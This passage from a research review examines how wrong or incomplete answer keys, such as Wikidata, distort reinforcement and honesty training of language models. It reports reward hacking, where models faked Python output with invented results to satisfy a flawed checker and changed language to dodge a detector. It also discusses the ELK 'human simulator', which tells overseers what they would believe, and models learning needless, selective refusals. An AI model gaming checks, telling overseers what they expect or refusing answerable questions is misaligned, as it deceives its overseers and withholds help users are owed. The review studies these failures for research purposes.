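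*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) addresses the same problem for human forecasters whose predictions are scored against an unreliable record of what happened. Scoring directly against that record gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Removing that reason requires knowing how often the record misses events that happened and how often it includes events that didn't.

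Testing the model with the same key wouldn't reveal the problem. When the model is 85.5% confident, the trainer would mark 85.5% of its answers right, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated. Only a more accurate key could show that 95% of those answers were true. Where the model and the key share a mistake, the same test would hide overconfidence instead, since the model would be almost certain of "Los Gatos" and the trainer would mark that answer right.

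The pressure to understate confidence is fairly weak. A model that kept saying 95% when the best report was 85.5% would lose the square of the difference, about 0.009 points per answer. With c = 3, falsely rejecting 10% of correct answers lowers the average reward for giving that answer by 0.38 points. A short training run might therefore leave stated confidence closer to the truth than the formula predicts, but still make the model abstain too much if it also penalizes wrong answers.

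A developer can also turn stated confidence into abstention later, by hiding every answer whose confidence is below some cutoff. *Honesty over Accuracy* does this with a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method, using a cutoff of c/(1 + c). If the model has learned to report q, the threshold shifts as before. With 10% false rejection, a cutoff of 75% hides every answer less than 83% likely to be true. A cutoff above 90% would hide every answer, even those certain to be true.

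## What happened when models were trained on wrong labels?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model to abstain, varies the errors in its answer key and counts how often the model says "I don't know". Several teams have trained language models on wrong marks in mathematics and programming, but those models had to answer every question. Another team measured how wrong labels change abstention, but only by resetting a cutoff on a finished model. A third measured their effect on confidence, using a small program that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Researchers have also trained models on facts that were new to them and counted refusals, but without varying whether the facts were true.

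### Reversing the marks

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed every mark on a random share of the problems, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of the problems reversed, it still reached 72.0%. Training failed at 50%, where a mark carries no information about whether an answer is right.

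Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a similar result in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and reversed all the marks for a random share of the tasks. With up to 20% of tasks reversed, the model's score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score with no marks reversed. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. They tested on only 90 problems, so the true effects could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

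Reversing every mark for a problem sounds harsher than reversing a few, but Plesner and colleagues show why a model can still learn from it. Let A be the margin by which an answer beats its group's average, which is what GRPO rewards. Reversing the whole group turns A into −A, so if a reversal happens with probability f, the average margin is

(1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A.

This stays positive as long as f is below one half, so the model keeps learning. Reversing the marks on single answers, which mixes right and wrong marks within a group, did more damage than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the model's best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9, though the 3.6 figure comes from only two runs.

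This kind of averaging works much less well with a faulty database. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a task, so a later pass could undo the harm of an earlier one. They note that their experiments don't cover a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. An outdated address in Wikidata is wrong every time the trainer uses it. Mathematics problems also share skills, so correct marks on other problems can outweigh a wrong one, but a model can't learn where Roku has its headquarters from correct marks on other companies' addresses.

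The kind of error matters as well as the amount. In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi compare two of the programming runs by Rad and colleagues, both with a total error rate (α + β) of 70%. The model scored 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. If the model were allowed to abstain, false rejections might well become more harmful than false acceptances, because they are the errors that make "I don't know" the more highly rewarded reply.

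### Models that tolerate much less

According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the TruthRL experiments, collapsed when Lv and colleagues trained it with reversed marks on 30% of the problems. The simple theory predicts only slower learning at that rate, since 1 − α − β is still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers a more specific explanation, that a model's tolerance for faulty rewards depends on how well it already handles the task. Faulty rewards produced no meaningful gains for Llama 3.1 8B in mathematics, or for either Llama or Qwen2.5-7B on hard logic puzzles. But both models improved on two kinds of logic task they already handled well, even with random rewards. A model's tolerance in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance on factual questions.

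Errors in training can also make a model worse at other subjects. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Cai and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with faulty marks.

Most of the reassuring results come from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Some of these models may have seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. Random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but if a model improves that much with random rewards, its score is weak evidence of how much harm wrong labels do.

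### Putting wrong answers in the key

A faulty database supplies wrong reference answers rather than swapping the marks for correct and incorrect responses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) directly tested the effect of wrong reference answers in mathematics.

Zhu and Kang began with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier researchers had collected as wrong. They checked 20 and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Incomplete lists and alternative names in Wikidata cause the same problems for trainers. Zhu and Kang used a stronger model and manual checks to remove the right answers, 16.4% of the collection, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Earlier reports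 that models learn well from entirely wrong answers had therefore relied partly on right answers.

They then trained the same Qwen model on keys with different shares of wrong answers. The loss in average score across five test sets grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer than it had before training.

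The wrong answers in this experiment were ones the model already tended to give, so it often matched them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct answer key, and a trainer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. The same problem arises when a model and Wikidata both wrongly place Roku in Los Gatos.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label in reinforcement learning. An "active" label is a wrong answer that the model produces, so training can reinforce it. An "inactive" label is one the model never produces, and it mainly wastes a training problem. But if the model has the option to abstain, a key it never matches teaches it to do so, as with the badly recorded properties in the previous section. Inactive labels, which do the least harm in mathematics, could therefore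 do the most to make a model needlessly cautious.

Random answer keys can harm a model even in mathematics. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower after training than before.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced reference answers with the model's own most common mistake, in sets of 2,048 problems. When up to 30% of the answers in the key were wrong, test scores stayed close to those from a correct key in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. But Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorizing. The Llama result may be more relevant to Wikidata, since a model has to memorize most addresses and founding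 dates rather than work them out.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and checked the reference queries by hand. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them, or 62%. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones. This experiment is closer to training on an uncorrected Wikidata key than any test with artificial errors. However, 62% is far above the likely error rate for most Wikidata properties, and the models again had no way to abstain.

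### Why "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

Gupta and Joshi explain these conflicting findings by the type of error. The work that found imperfect marking good enough reversed marks at random, and random errors partly cancel out. The work that found it destructive used wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes, so the errors all pushed the model the same way.

The measured losses are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Reversing the marks on 40% of problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 3.8 points. Making half of the answer key wrong lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by a little over 3 points, even with training methods designed to cope with errors. Much of the disagreement between the papers is about what to compare these losses with.

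Lv and colleagues trained a model that initially scored 5%. Its score peaked at 75.8% with accurate marking and at 72.0% when the marking was reversed on 40% of problems. Most of this improvement didn't depend on correct marks, because rewarding the model for stock phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers at all, produced a peak of 70.2%. The 3.8-point loss from wrong marks looks small against the starting score, which is the comparison Lv and colleagues make, but it is large against the phrase-reward result. Accurate marking added 5.6 points to that result and the partly reversed marking added only 1.8, so the errors removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers. This fraction is rough because these are peak scores and the phrase reward is an imperfect baseline.

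This second comparison fits honesty training better, because a reward that ignores correctness can teach a model a style of reasoning but not which of its facts are right.

A model's accuracy also affects how many of its answers a wrong key marks incorrectly. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the model's most common answer to each problem served as the key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the marks were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key and so is still correctly marked wrong. This works only while the model is usually wrong. If a model gives a company's true address nine times in ten, a key with the old address will give the wrong mark to at least nine answers in ten.

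### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares random errors with systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. Two models were trained to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task on which both began at about 20% accuracy and could reach around 90%. Knowing every true answer made it possible to add faults to the checker one at a time and measure the effect of each. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right answer on their first attempt.

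| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
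| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random faults did very little harm to Qwen and rather more to OLMo. Training with a checker that accepted any reply containing "python" destroyed both models' ability to do the task. They learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result, which the checker always accepted. Accepting any reply containing "Certainly" did less harm because a model can open with that word and still do the sum correctly.

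The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, a checker that accepted wrong answers in only one direction, either too high or too low, let through fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted errors in both directions, but it led to worse results. How often a model already produces the trigger also matters. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python", so the fault that accepted "python" replies had no effect on it. When the checker accepted these replies only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit the fault.

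Models can also learn to avoid being wrongly rejected when the checker's errors follow a pattern. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both recovered most of their accuracy after a delay.

A model in honesty training has fewer ways to get around a wrong answer in the key. If the key has an old address, no change of language or format will make the true one acceptable. The model can learn to give the old address, or it can say "I don't know", which requires no knowledge. "I don't know" is the same short reply for every question, so a model that has begun to use it can easily repeat it. In that respect it resembles the trigger words, though it earns full marks only under rules like the TruthRL variant that rewards abstaining on questions labelled unknown. Nobody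 has tested whether the two are similar in other ways.

The faults in this experiment were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi also report on natural ones, which had milder effects. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. Training with these errors corrected raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Zhang and colleagues studied programming tests that passed some wrong programs. The faulty tests raised reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The models apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

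### A cutoff set with wrong labels

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) measured abstention itself in models that describe pictures. Their method splits each description into claims, asks the model whether each is true, and deletes those for which the probability of "Yes" falls below a cutoff. If no claims remain, the model has abstained. To choose the cutoff, they used 400 pictures with every claim labelled true or false, and took the lowest value that kept the estimated share of false claims safely under 10%.

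The researchers then reversed some of those labels at random, chose a new cutoff, and tested it on other pictures whose labels had not been reversed. The model, LLaVA-1.5, stayed the same throughout.

| Labels reversed | Cutoff | Descriptions withheld | False claims among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 25.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 53.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 67.8% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 0.964 | 77.1% | under 0.1% |

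Abstention rose so steeply because, with 15% of the labels reversed, even a set of entirely true claims would look 15% false, which is over the limit. Raising the cutoff can't remove these apparent errors, because they are unrelated to the model's confidence. But the method counts a withheld description as containing no false claims, so withholding more descriptions lowers the average share of false claims. The method also subtracts a safety margin, which leaves an allowance of about 4.6%. Even if every surviving claim were true, the method would have to withhold at least 69% of the descriptions to meet that allowance (1 − 0.046/0.15).

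This result agrees with the direction of the threshold formula, in which false rejection favors caution. It also confirms that the damage can look like an improvement, since the share of false claims fell almost to zero while three-quarters of the descriptions disappeared. But the size of the effect is specific to this method and its 10% limit. The researchers trained no model, and they reversed labels evenly in both directions. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic errors could instead make the cutoff too low, for instance if the labels regularly marked false claims as true.

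### Confidence after training on wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained Laya, a classifier that reads a message and chooses among options such as the department that should handle it. They randomly replaced a share of its 2,818 training labels with other options, then tested it on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

The last column of the table is a rough prediction based on the previous section's argument about stated confidence. It equals the confidence of the model trained on the original labels multiplied by the share of labels left intact.

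| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9% | 93.5% | – |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 84% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | 56% |

The prediction is close in all three cases. With no labels replaced, the model was 6.6 points too confident, and with 40% replaced it was 24.3 points too cautious. At 10%, accuracy hardly changed but confidence fell by more than 11 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. The usual measure of calibration error would not have revealed it either, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from excess caution. It was 6.4% with a tenth of the labels replaced and 7.0% with none.

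Systematic errors had a different effect from random ones. Khan and Misri also replaced 20% of the labels with the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements at the same rate, but the model was underconfident by only 7.2 points instead of 12.3. When wrong labels are consistent, a model can learn the wrong answer as well as doubt the right one.

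Each row with label errors comes from a single training run. The software also adjusted the model's confidence using a sample of the same faulty labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of training. A trainer who used one Wikidata answer key for both steps would combine the two effects in the same way. The larger uncertainty is whether a language model that writes its confidence in words would respond as strongly to wrong labels as a classifier that assigns a probability to every option.

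### False answers as examples to imitate

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce its training examples. R-Tuning's examples include the answer from the answer key, so when that answer is false, the model is trained to repeat it. The effect probably depends on whether the model knows the correct answer.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how wrong labels affect a model that has access to the truth. It used questions whose answers appear in a passage the model can read, and replaced some of the training answers with answers to unrelated questions. For Qwen2-0.5B, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 68.0 to 60.9 with 20% of the training answers replaced, and to 49.7 with 40%. Llama-2-7B fell from 85.7 to 79.0 at 20%, then scored 52.2 at 30% and 73.9 at 40%. That pattern is odd enough that no single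 figure deserves much weight. Typing errors in the passages made little difference.

Those replacements were mostly absurd, whereas database errors are usually plausible, such as a founding date that is off by two years. A model may more easily learn plausible errors without getting noticeably worse at other things.

If a model doesn't know the truth, a false value is just another unfamiliar fact to it. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and others used questions made from Wikidata and found that teaching a model facts it hadn't learned before makes it more prone to invent answers. This is probably because such examples reward the model for replying confidently when it has nothing to base the reply on.

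In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on ordinary training conversations. They split the replies in 3,468 conversations into claims. Before training Qwen3-4B, they asked it several questions about each claim and removed any it couldn't recall consistently. About 79% of the factual claims remained. They then trained one copy of the model on the original replies and another on the edited ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

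The model trained on the original replies refused 4 requests, and evidence supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the edited replies refused 252 requests, and the supported share rose to 56%. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the original-reply model had made things up. But the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the edited-reply model also refused some questions about well-known things. Editing could replace a reply with a refusal if too little of it remained, so some training examples may have directly taught the model to refuse.

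Becker and colleagues varied whether the model knew a claim, but not whether the claim was true, so we can only infer the effect of false answers from their results. Suppose Wikidata gives the wrong founding year for an obscure college. A model that never learned the year can't distinguish this example from a true one, so training on either should encourage guessing about equally. With the false example, the model is also trained to give the wrong year. If the model already knows the right year, the example contradicts what it knows.

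R-Tuning's "I am unsure" limits the harm in both cases. The "I don't know" variant avoids teaching the false date, but it would train a model that could already give the right year to withhold it.

A false value is harder to catch when the model already gives it as an answer. Becker and colleagues point out that the things a model can recall may include false beliefs. If a model consistently answered "Los Gatos", Roku's old address, a recall check would count that answer as known and leave it in the training examples.

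## Does the model learn what is true or what the database says?

Suppose a model can reliably name the children of a famous politician, but Wikidata lists only some of them. The experiments on wrong labels don't settle what honesty training would do to this model, but there are three main possibilities.

The model could average out the errors. Most of the other marks agree with what it knows, so it would learn to answer when it is sure and would still name the politician's children. It could instead become more cautious in general and decline more questions of every kind, including questions about birthplaces it knows just as well. Or it could become selectively cautious, learning which kinds of fact the database records badly and declining only those.

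| Result of training | A well-known politician's children | The same politician's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Answers | Answers |
| General caution | Abstains more often | Abstains more often, by about as much |
| Selective caution | Abstains much more often | Answers |

An overall abstention rate doesn't show whether a model is too cautious in general or only on certain topics. If half of the test questions are about people's children and half are about their birthplaces, a model that needlessly declines 30% of each has the same overall rate as one that needlessly declines 60% of the questions about children and none about birthplaces.

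Selective caution is the more worrying result for honesty, because the model would then say "I don't know" based on how the trainer marks answers rather than on what it knows. If the key has a wrong value instead of a gap, the model could also learn to repeat that value, such as Roku's old headquarters.

### The latent-knowledge argument

A well-known argument from AI safety suggests that flawed labels make a model more likely to learn what the database says than what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor may have detected this even though the picture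 looks normal. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label.

Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A "direct translator" turns what the predictor has worked out into an answer. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. As long as every label is correct, the two give the same answers in training. If a person mislabels a scene, only the human simulator matches the label, so training favors it.

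The same reasoning applies if Wikidata supplies the labels. A database simulator, which gives whatever answer the key will accept, scores as well as an honest model on correct entries and better on faulty ones. For example, if the key lists only half of all children and an answer marked wrong loses three points, the simulator would never name a child, so it would lose fewer points than a model that gave the names it knew.

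To simulate Wikidata in full, a model would have to know what the database records about each item. Selective caution requires only a crude rule, such as declining any question that asks who someone's children are. The model can apply that rule from the wording of the question, without knowing which children are missing from the database.

Christiano and colleagues write that, in a sense, their argument allows no systematic error, but they also expect some margin. If training on perfect labels would produce an honest reporter, a small enough number of errors shouldn't change that. In their example, a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples to learn honesty could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Answer keys built from Wikidata are unlikely to be that accurate. HonestyBench has 301,653 training questions that draw on Wikidata, so an error rate of 1% in those questions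 would mean about 3,000 wrong answers. However, the 1 in 10,000 example describes a level of error that should be safe, and training might still produce an honest reporter with far more errors.

The argument shows which behavior earns more reward, but not which one a model will learn. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has one plausible way to fail. They consider errors in the labels easier to deal with than the risk of learning the simulator from perfect labels, though they note that others, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have put more weight on the errors. Honest answers may also be easier to learn here than in the vault example, because a language model can already answer factual questions before honesty training, whereas the reporter has to learn to translate the predictor's calculations.

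### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors?

Experiments with real models suggest that a model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, though not as accurate as it would be with correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models label 22 sets of yes-or-no questions, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supplied the labels, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 could reach with correct labels.

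The larger models, or students, still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. Bigger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Students also tended to improve at first and then copy more errors as training went on. Stopping training at the best moment closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the true labels.

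The effect of the errors also depended on how easily a student could predict them. In one experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, and the student was little better than its supervisor. They then produced labels of the same accuracy by reversing correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than those labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a predictable supervisor. The student learned the predictable errors but not the random ones, and its accuracy was close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

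In another test, all the errors were on the longest questions. Student models learned this pattern much faster than they learned the ordinary mistakes of a weak model.

Wikidata has both scattered errors and errors that affect a whole property. A mistyped founding date follows no pattern that a model could use, but Wikidata omits children for a large share of families, and a model can tell when a question is about children. These experiments suggest that a model would filter out many of the scattered errors and learn the ones that affect a whole property, so it may become cautious mainly about those properties.

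Even the encouraging result for random errors applies only partly to abstention, because the students had to choose between yes and no. When a model can abstain, random false rejections raise the confidence it needs to answer. A model that averaged over them perfectly would therefore still become more cautious about everything, slightly if the penalty for a wrong answer is small and severely if it is large.

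Researchers have since tried to explain why students outperform their supervisors, often with simple mathematical models. According to one explanation, summarized in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ in how much they help the same student. If that also holds for databases, a trainer couldn't predict the damage from Wikidata's overall error rate alone.

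*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several rival explanations. The student may have greater capacity than the teacher, its training may include stronger constraints against fitting every label, or training may stop before it has learned the teacher's errors. The difference matters for honesty training because, if stopping early protects the student, a trainer who went through a Wikidata key many times would lose much of that protection.

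A student may also outperform its supervisor because the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If this explanation is right, a model would be least likely to correct an answer key that shares its mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most earlier studies assumed clean data, although in practice the supervisor and the data often both contain systematic biases.

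Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their students had no special practice at imitating small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. The same concern applies to Wikidata. Because it is public and its facts appear on many other websites, a language model may already have learned much of what Wikidata records. That would make Wikidata's errors easier to copy than those of an unfamiliar small model.

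### What internal states show

A model that says "I don't know" may still have the answer in its internal activity. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity to tell true answers from false ones.

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to test whether models know more than they express. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. Some methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to give an answer or to call that answer true. On average, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best of these output-based methods. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

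One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first.

The models had this gap without any training on a faulty key. Researchers who found hidden knowledge in a model after honesty training on Wikidata would therefore need to check whether the gap had grown during the training.

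A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer can also be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model is likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe's output can differ. But most such disagreements occurred when either the model or the probe was uncertain.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing selective errors. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the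 difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than those used to train the probe.

Selective caution could work in a similar way, with the word "children" in place of "Bob". The model would change its reply in response to the cue, but a probe could still find the right answer. The comparison has two weaknesses. These models were also trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question under Alice's name, whereas a model trained only on a faulty key wouldn't be. And the question sets about capitals and authors, which are among the most similar to Wikidata questions, gave no reliable result on the harder questions, because the scores marking the two ends of the scale were nearly the same.

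### Can a model lose its sense of what it knows?

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had become less honest after further training. A version of Llama 3.1 8B made up answers to unanswerable questions more often after training on HotpotQA. Probes of the model's internal activity could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the probes had been trained on the original model. The researchers concluded that the model could still recognize the limits of its knowledge but had become worse at expressing them.

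They also report that honesty recovered sharply after only 60 steps of training on examples made with R-Tuning's method. But their results suggest that much of this recovery came from the model refusing more questions in general. On FalseQA, a set that includes questions with false premises, retraining raised the model's score for identifying unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.6. A model that refused everything would score about 67 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Retraining also slightly narrowed the gap between the model's refusal rates for the two kinds of question, from 23 to 21 percentage points. If the test was evenly balanced, these figures imply that refusals rose from about 50% to 86% of unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% of answerable ones.

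The evidence from the probes doesn't have this problem and gives some reason to hope that a model could recover from training on a faulty key. However, Shi and colleagues tested questions that nobody could answer, which may differ in recognizable ways from ordinary ones, whereas a question about a politician's children looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. Their models had also learned to answer too often, while missing entries in Wikidata would mostly teach a model to answer too rarely.

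### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked models about people's parents, spouses and birth dates and checked the answers against Wikidata. They separated wrong answers that draw on something the model has learned about the person (associated errors) from those that don't (unassociated errors). A model makes an associated error when it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it strongly links him to the city. A made-up birthplace for someone who barely appears in its training data is an unassociated error.

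In Llama 3 8B, probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 at distinguishing right answers from unassociated errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.58 to 0.69 when the errors were associated. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, and is a much weaker indicator of whether what it recalls is true.

Errors in Wikidata could account for part of this result. If the model gave a true answer that Wikidata lacked, the researchers would count it as an error, but inside the model it would look like any other right answer. Suppose the best probe scored 0.93 at detecting real associated errors and 0.5 on true answers marked wrong. For the overall score to fall to 0.69, about 56% of the supposed associated errors would have to be true answers. The researchers would then have marked about 18% of all the model's true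 answers wrong. That seems too high for facts such as birth dates and parents, so the main finding probably holds.

The researchers also trained the model to refuse, using 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, now paired with refusals, and 1,000 that it had answered correctly, with their answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when it had been confidently wrong than when it knew the answer. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

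A scattered error in Wikidata is much like an associated error, because in both cases the model recalls an answer strongly and the trainer tells it to refuse. Since refusals carried over so poorly between such cases, a few wrong entries about well-known people may not teach the model much about others, which would favor averaging. An incomplete property such as children is different because all the questions share an obvious cue. The needless refusals are a separate problem. They appeared even though the known questions had kept their answers in training, so a researcher who trained on Wikidata and found more of them couldn't assume that the database was responsible.

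### Probes need a better key

A probe can't show whether a model has learned what is true or what the database says if the probe's labels come from that database. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on answers that a judge had graded against an answer key. If the key listed only one of a book's two authors, the probe could learn to treat the other as wrong. If the model and the key both gave Roku's old address, Los Gatos, the probe could learn to treat that answer as right.

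Mallen and colleagues found that, across their question sets, a probe trained on Bob's systematically wrong labels scored 0.53 for truth on hard questions, barely better than guessing, while one trained on Alice's correct labels scored 0.87. Wikidata is far more accurate than Bob, so its errors should have a smaller effect, but that effect would be largest for the properties where the database is least accurate.

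Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping to four hard-to-guess properties that usually have a single value and removing questions with more than one recorded answer. This was sensible for measuring hidden knowledge, but it excluded founders, headquarters and birthplaces, which can have several answers or answers at different levels of detail. They also left out children, partly to save computation. We can therefore learn little from their 40% figure about the properties most likely to cause problems in an answer key. They also warn that a single labelling error can completely change the result on their strictest measure, which requires every right answer to rank above every wrong one.

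### A test that would separate the outcomes

Researchers could distinguish the three outcomes by training one copy of the model on the original answer key and another on a corrected one. They would choose some well-recorded properties, such as birthplace, and some poorly recorded ones, such as children and headquarters. People would then check several thousand facts against primary sources, including all those on which the model and Wikidata agree, because the two may share a mistake. The researchers would also need to remove ambiguous questions from both keys, so that the keys differ only in the database's errors.

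Before training, the researchers would ask the model each question many times and mark its answers against the corrected key. They could then pair a question about a child's name with one about a birthplace that the model knew equally well. Next, they would train one copy of the model on each key, with the same questions and penalties. They would train a third copy on the corrected key with random marking errors added, as many as the original key causes but spread evenly across the properties. Comparing the three copies would show how much of the model's caution comes from the number of errors and how much from their pattern.

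The final test would use audited facts about people and companies that didn't appear in training. These made-up abstention rates for well-known facts show what each outcome would look like:

| Training and outcome | Children | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected key | 10% | 10% |
| Original key, averaging | 10% | 10% |
| Original key, general caution | 30% | 30% |
| Original key, selective caution | 50% | 10% |

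Let C be the abstention rate for children and B the rate for birthplaces. The extra caution about children is

D = (C with original key − C with corrected key) − (B with original key − B with corrected key).

In the example, D is 40 percentage points for selective caution and zero for both general caution and averaging. The change in B distinguishes the latter two. Subtracting the results for the corrected key also removes from the comparison the needless refusals that honesty training causes with any key.

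How researchers ask the questions could distort the result. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic problems. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Offering a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the extra option, the models got about 66% of the declined questions right. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence of bias rather than inability, but guessing alone would get 50% right, so the result would also fit models that could solve about a third of those problems and guessed the rest.

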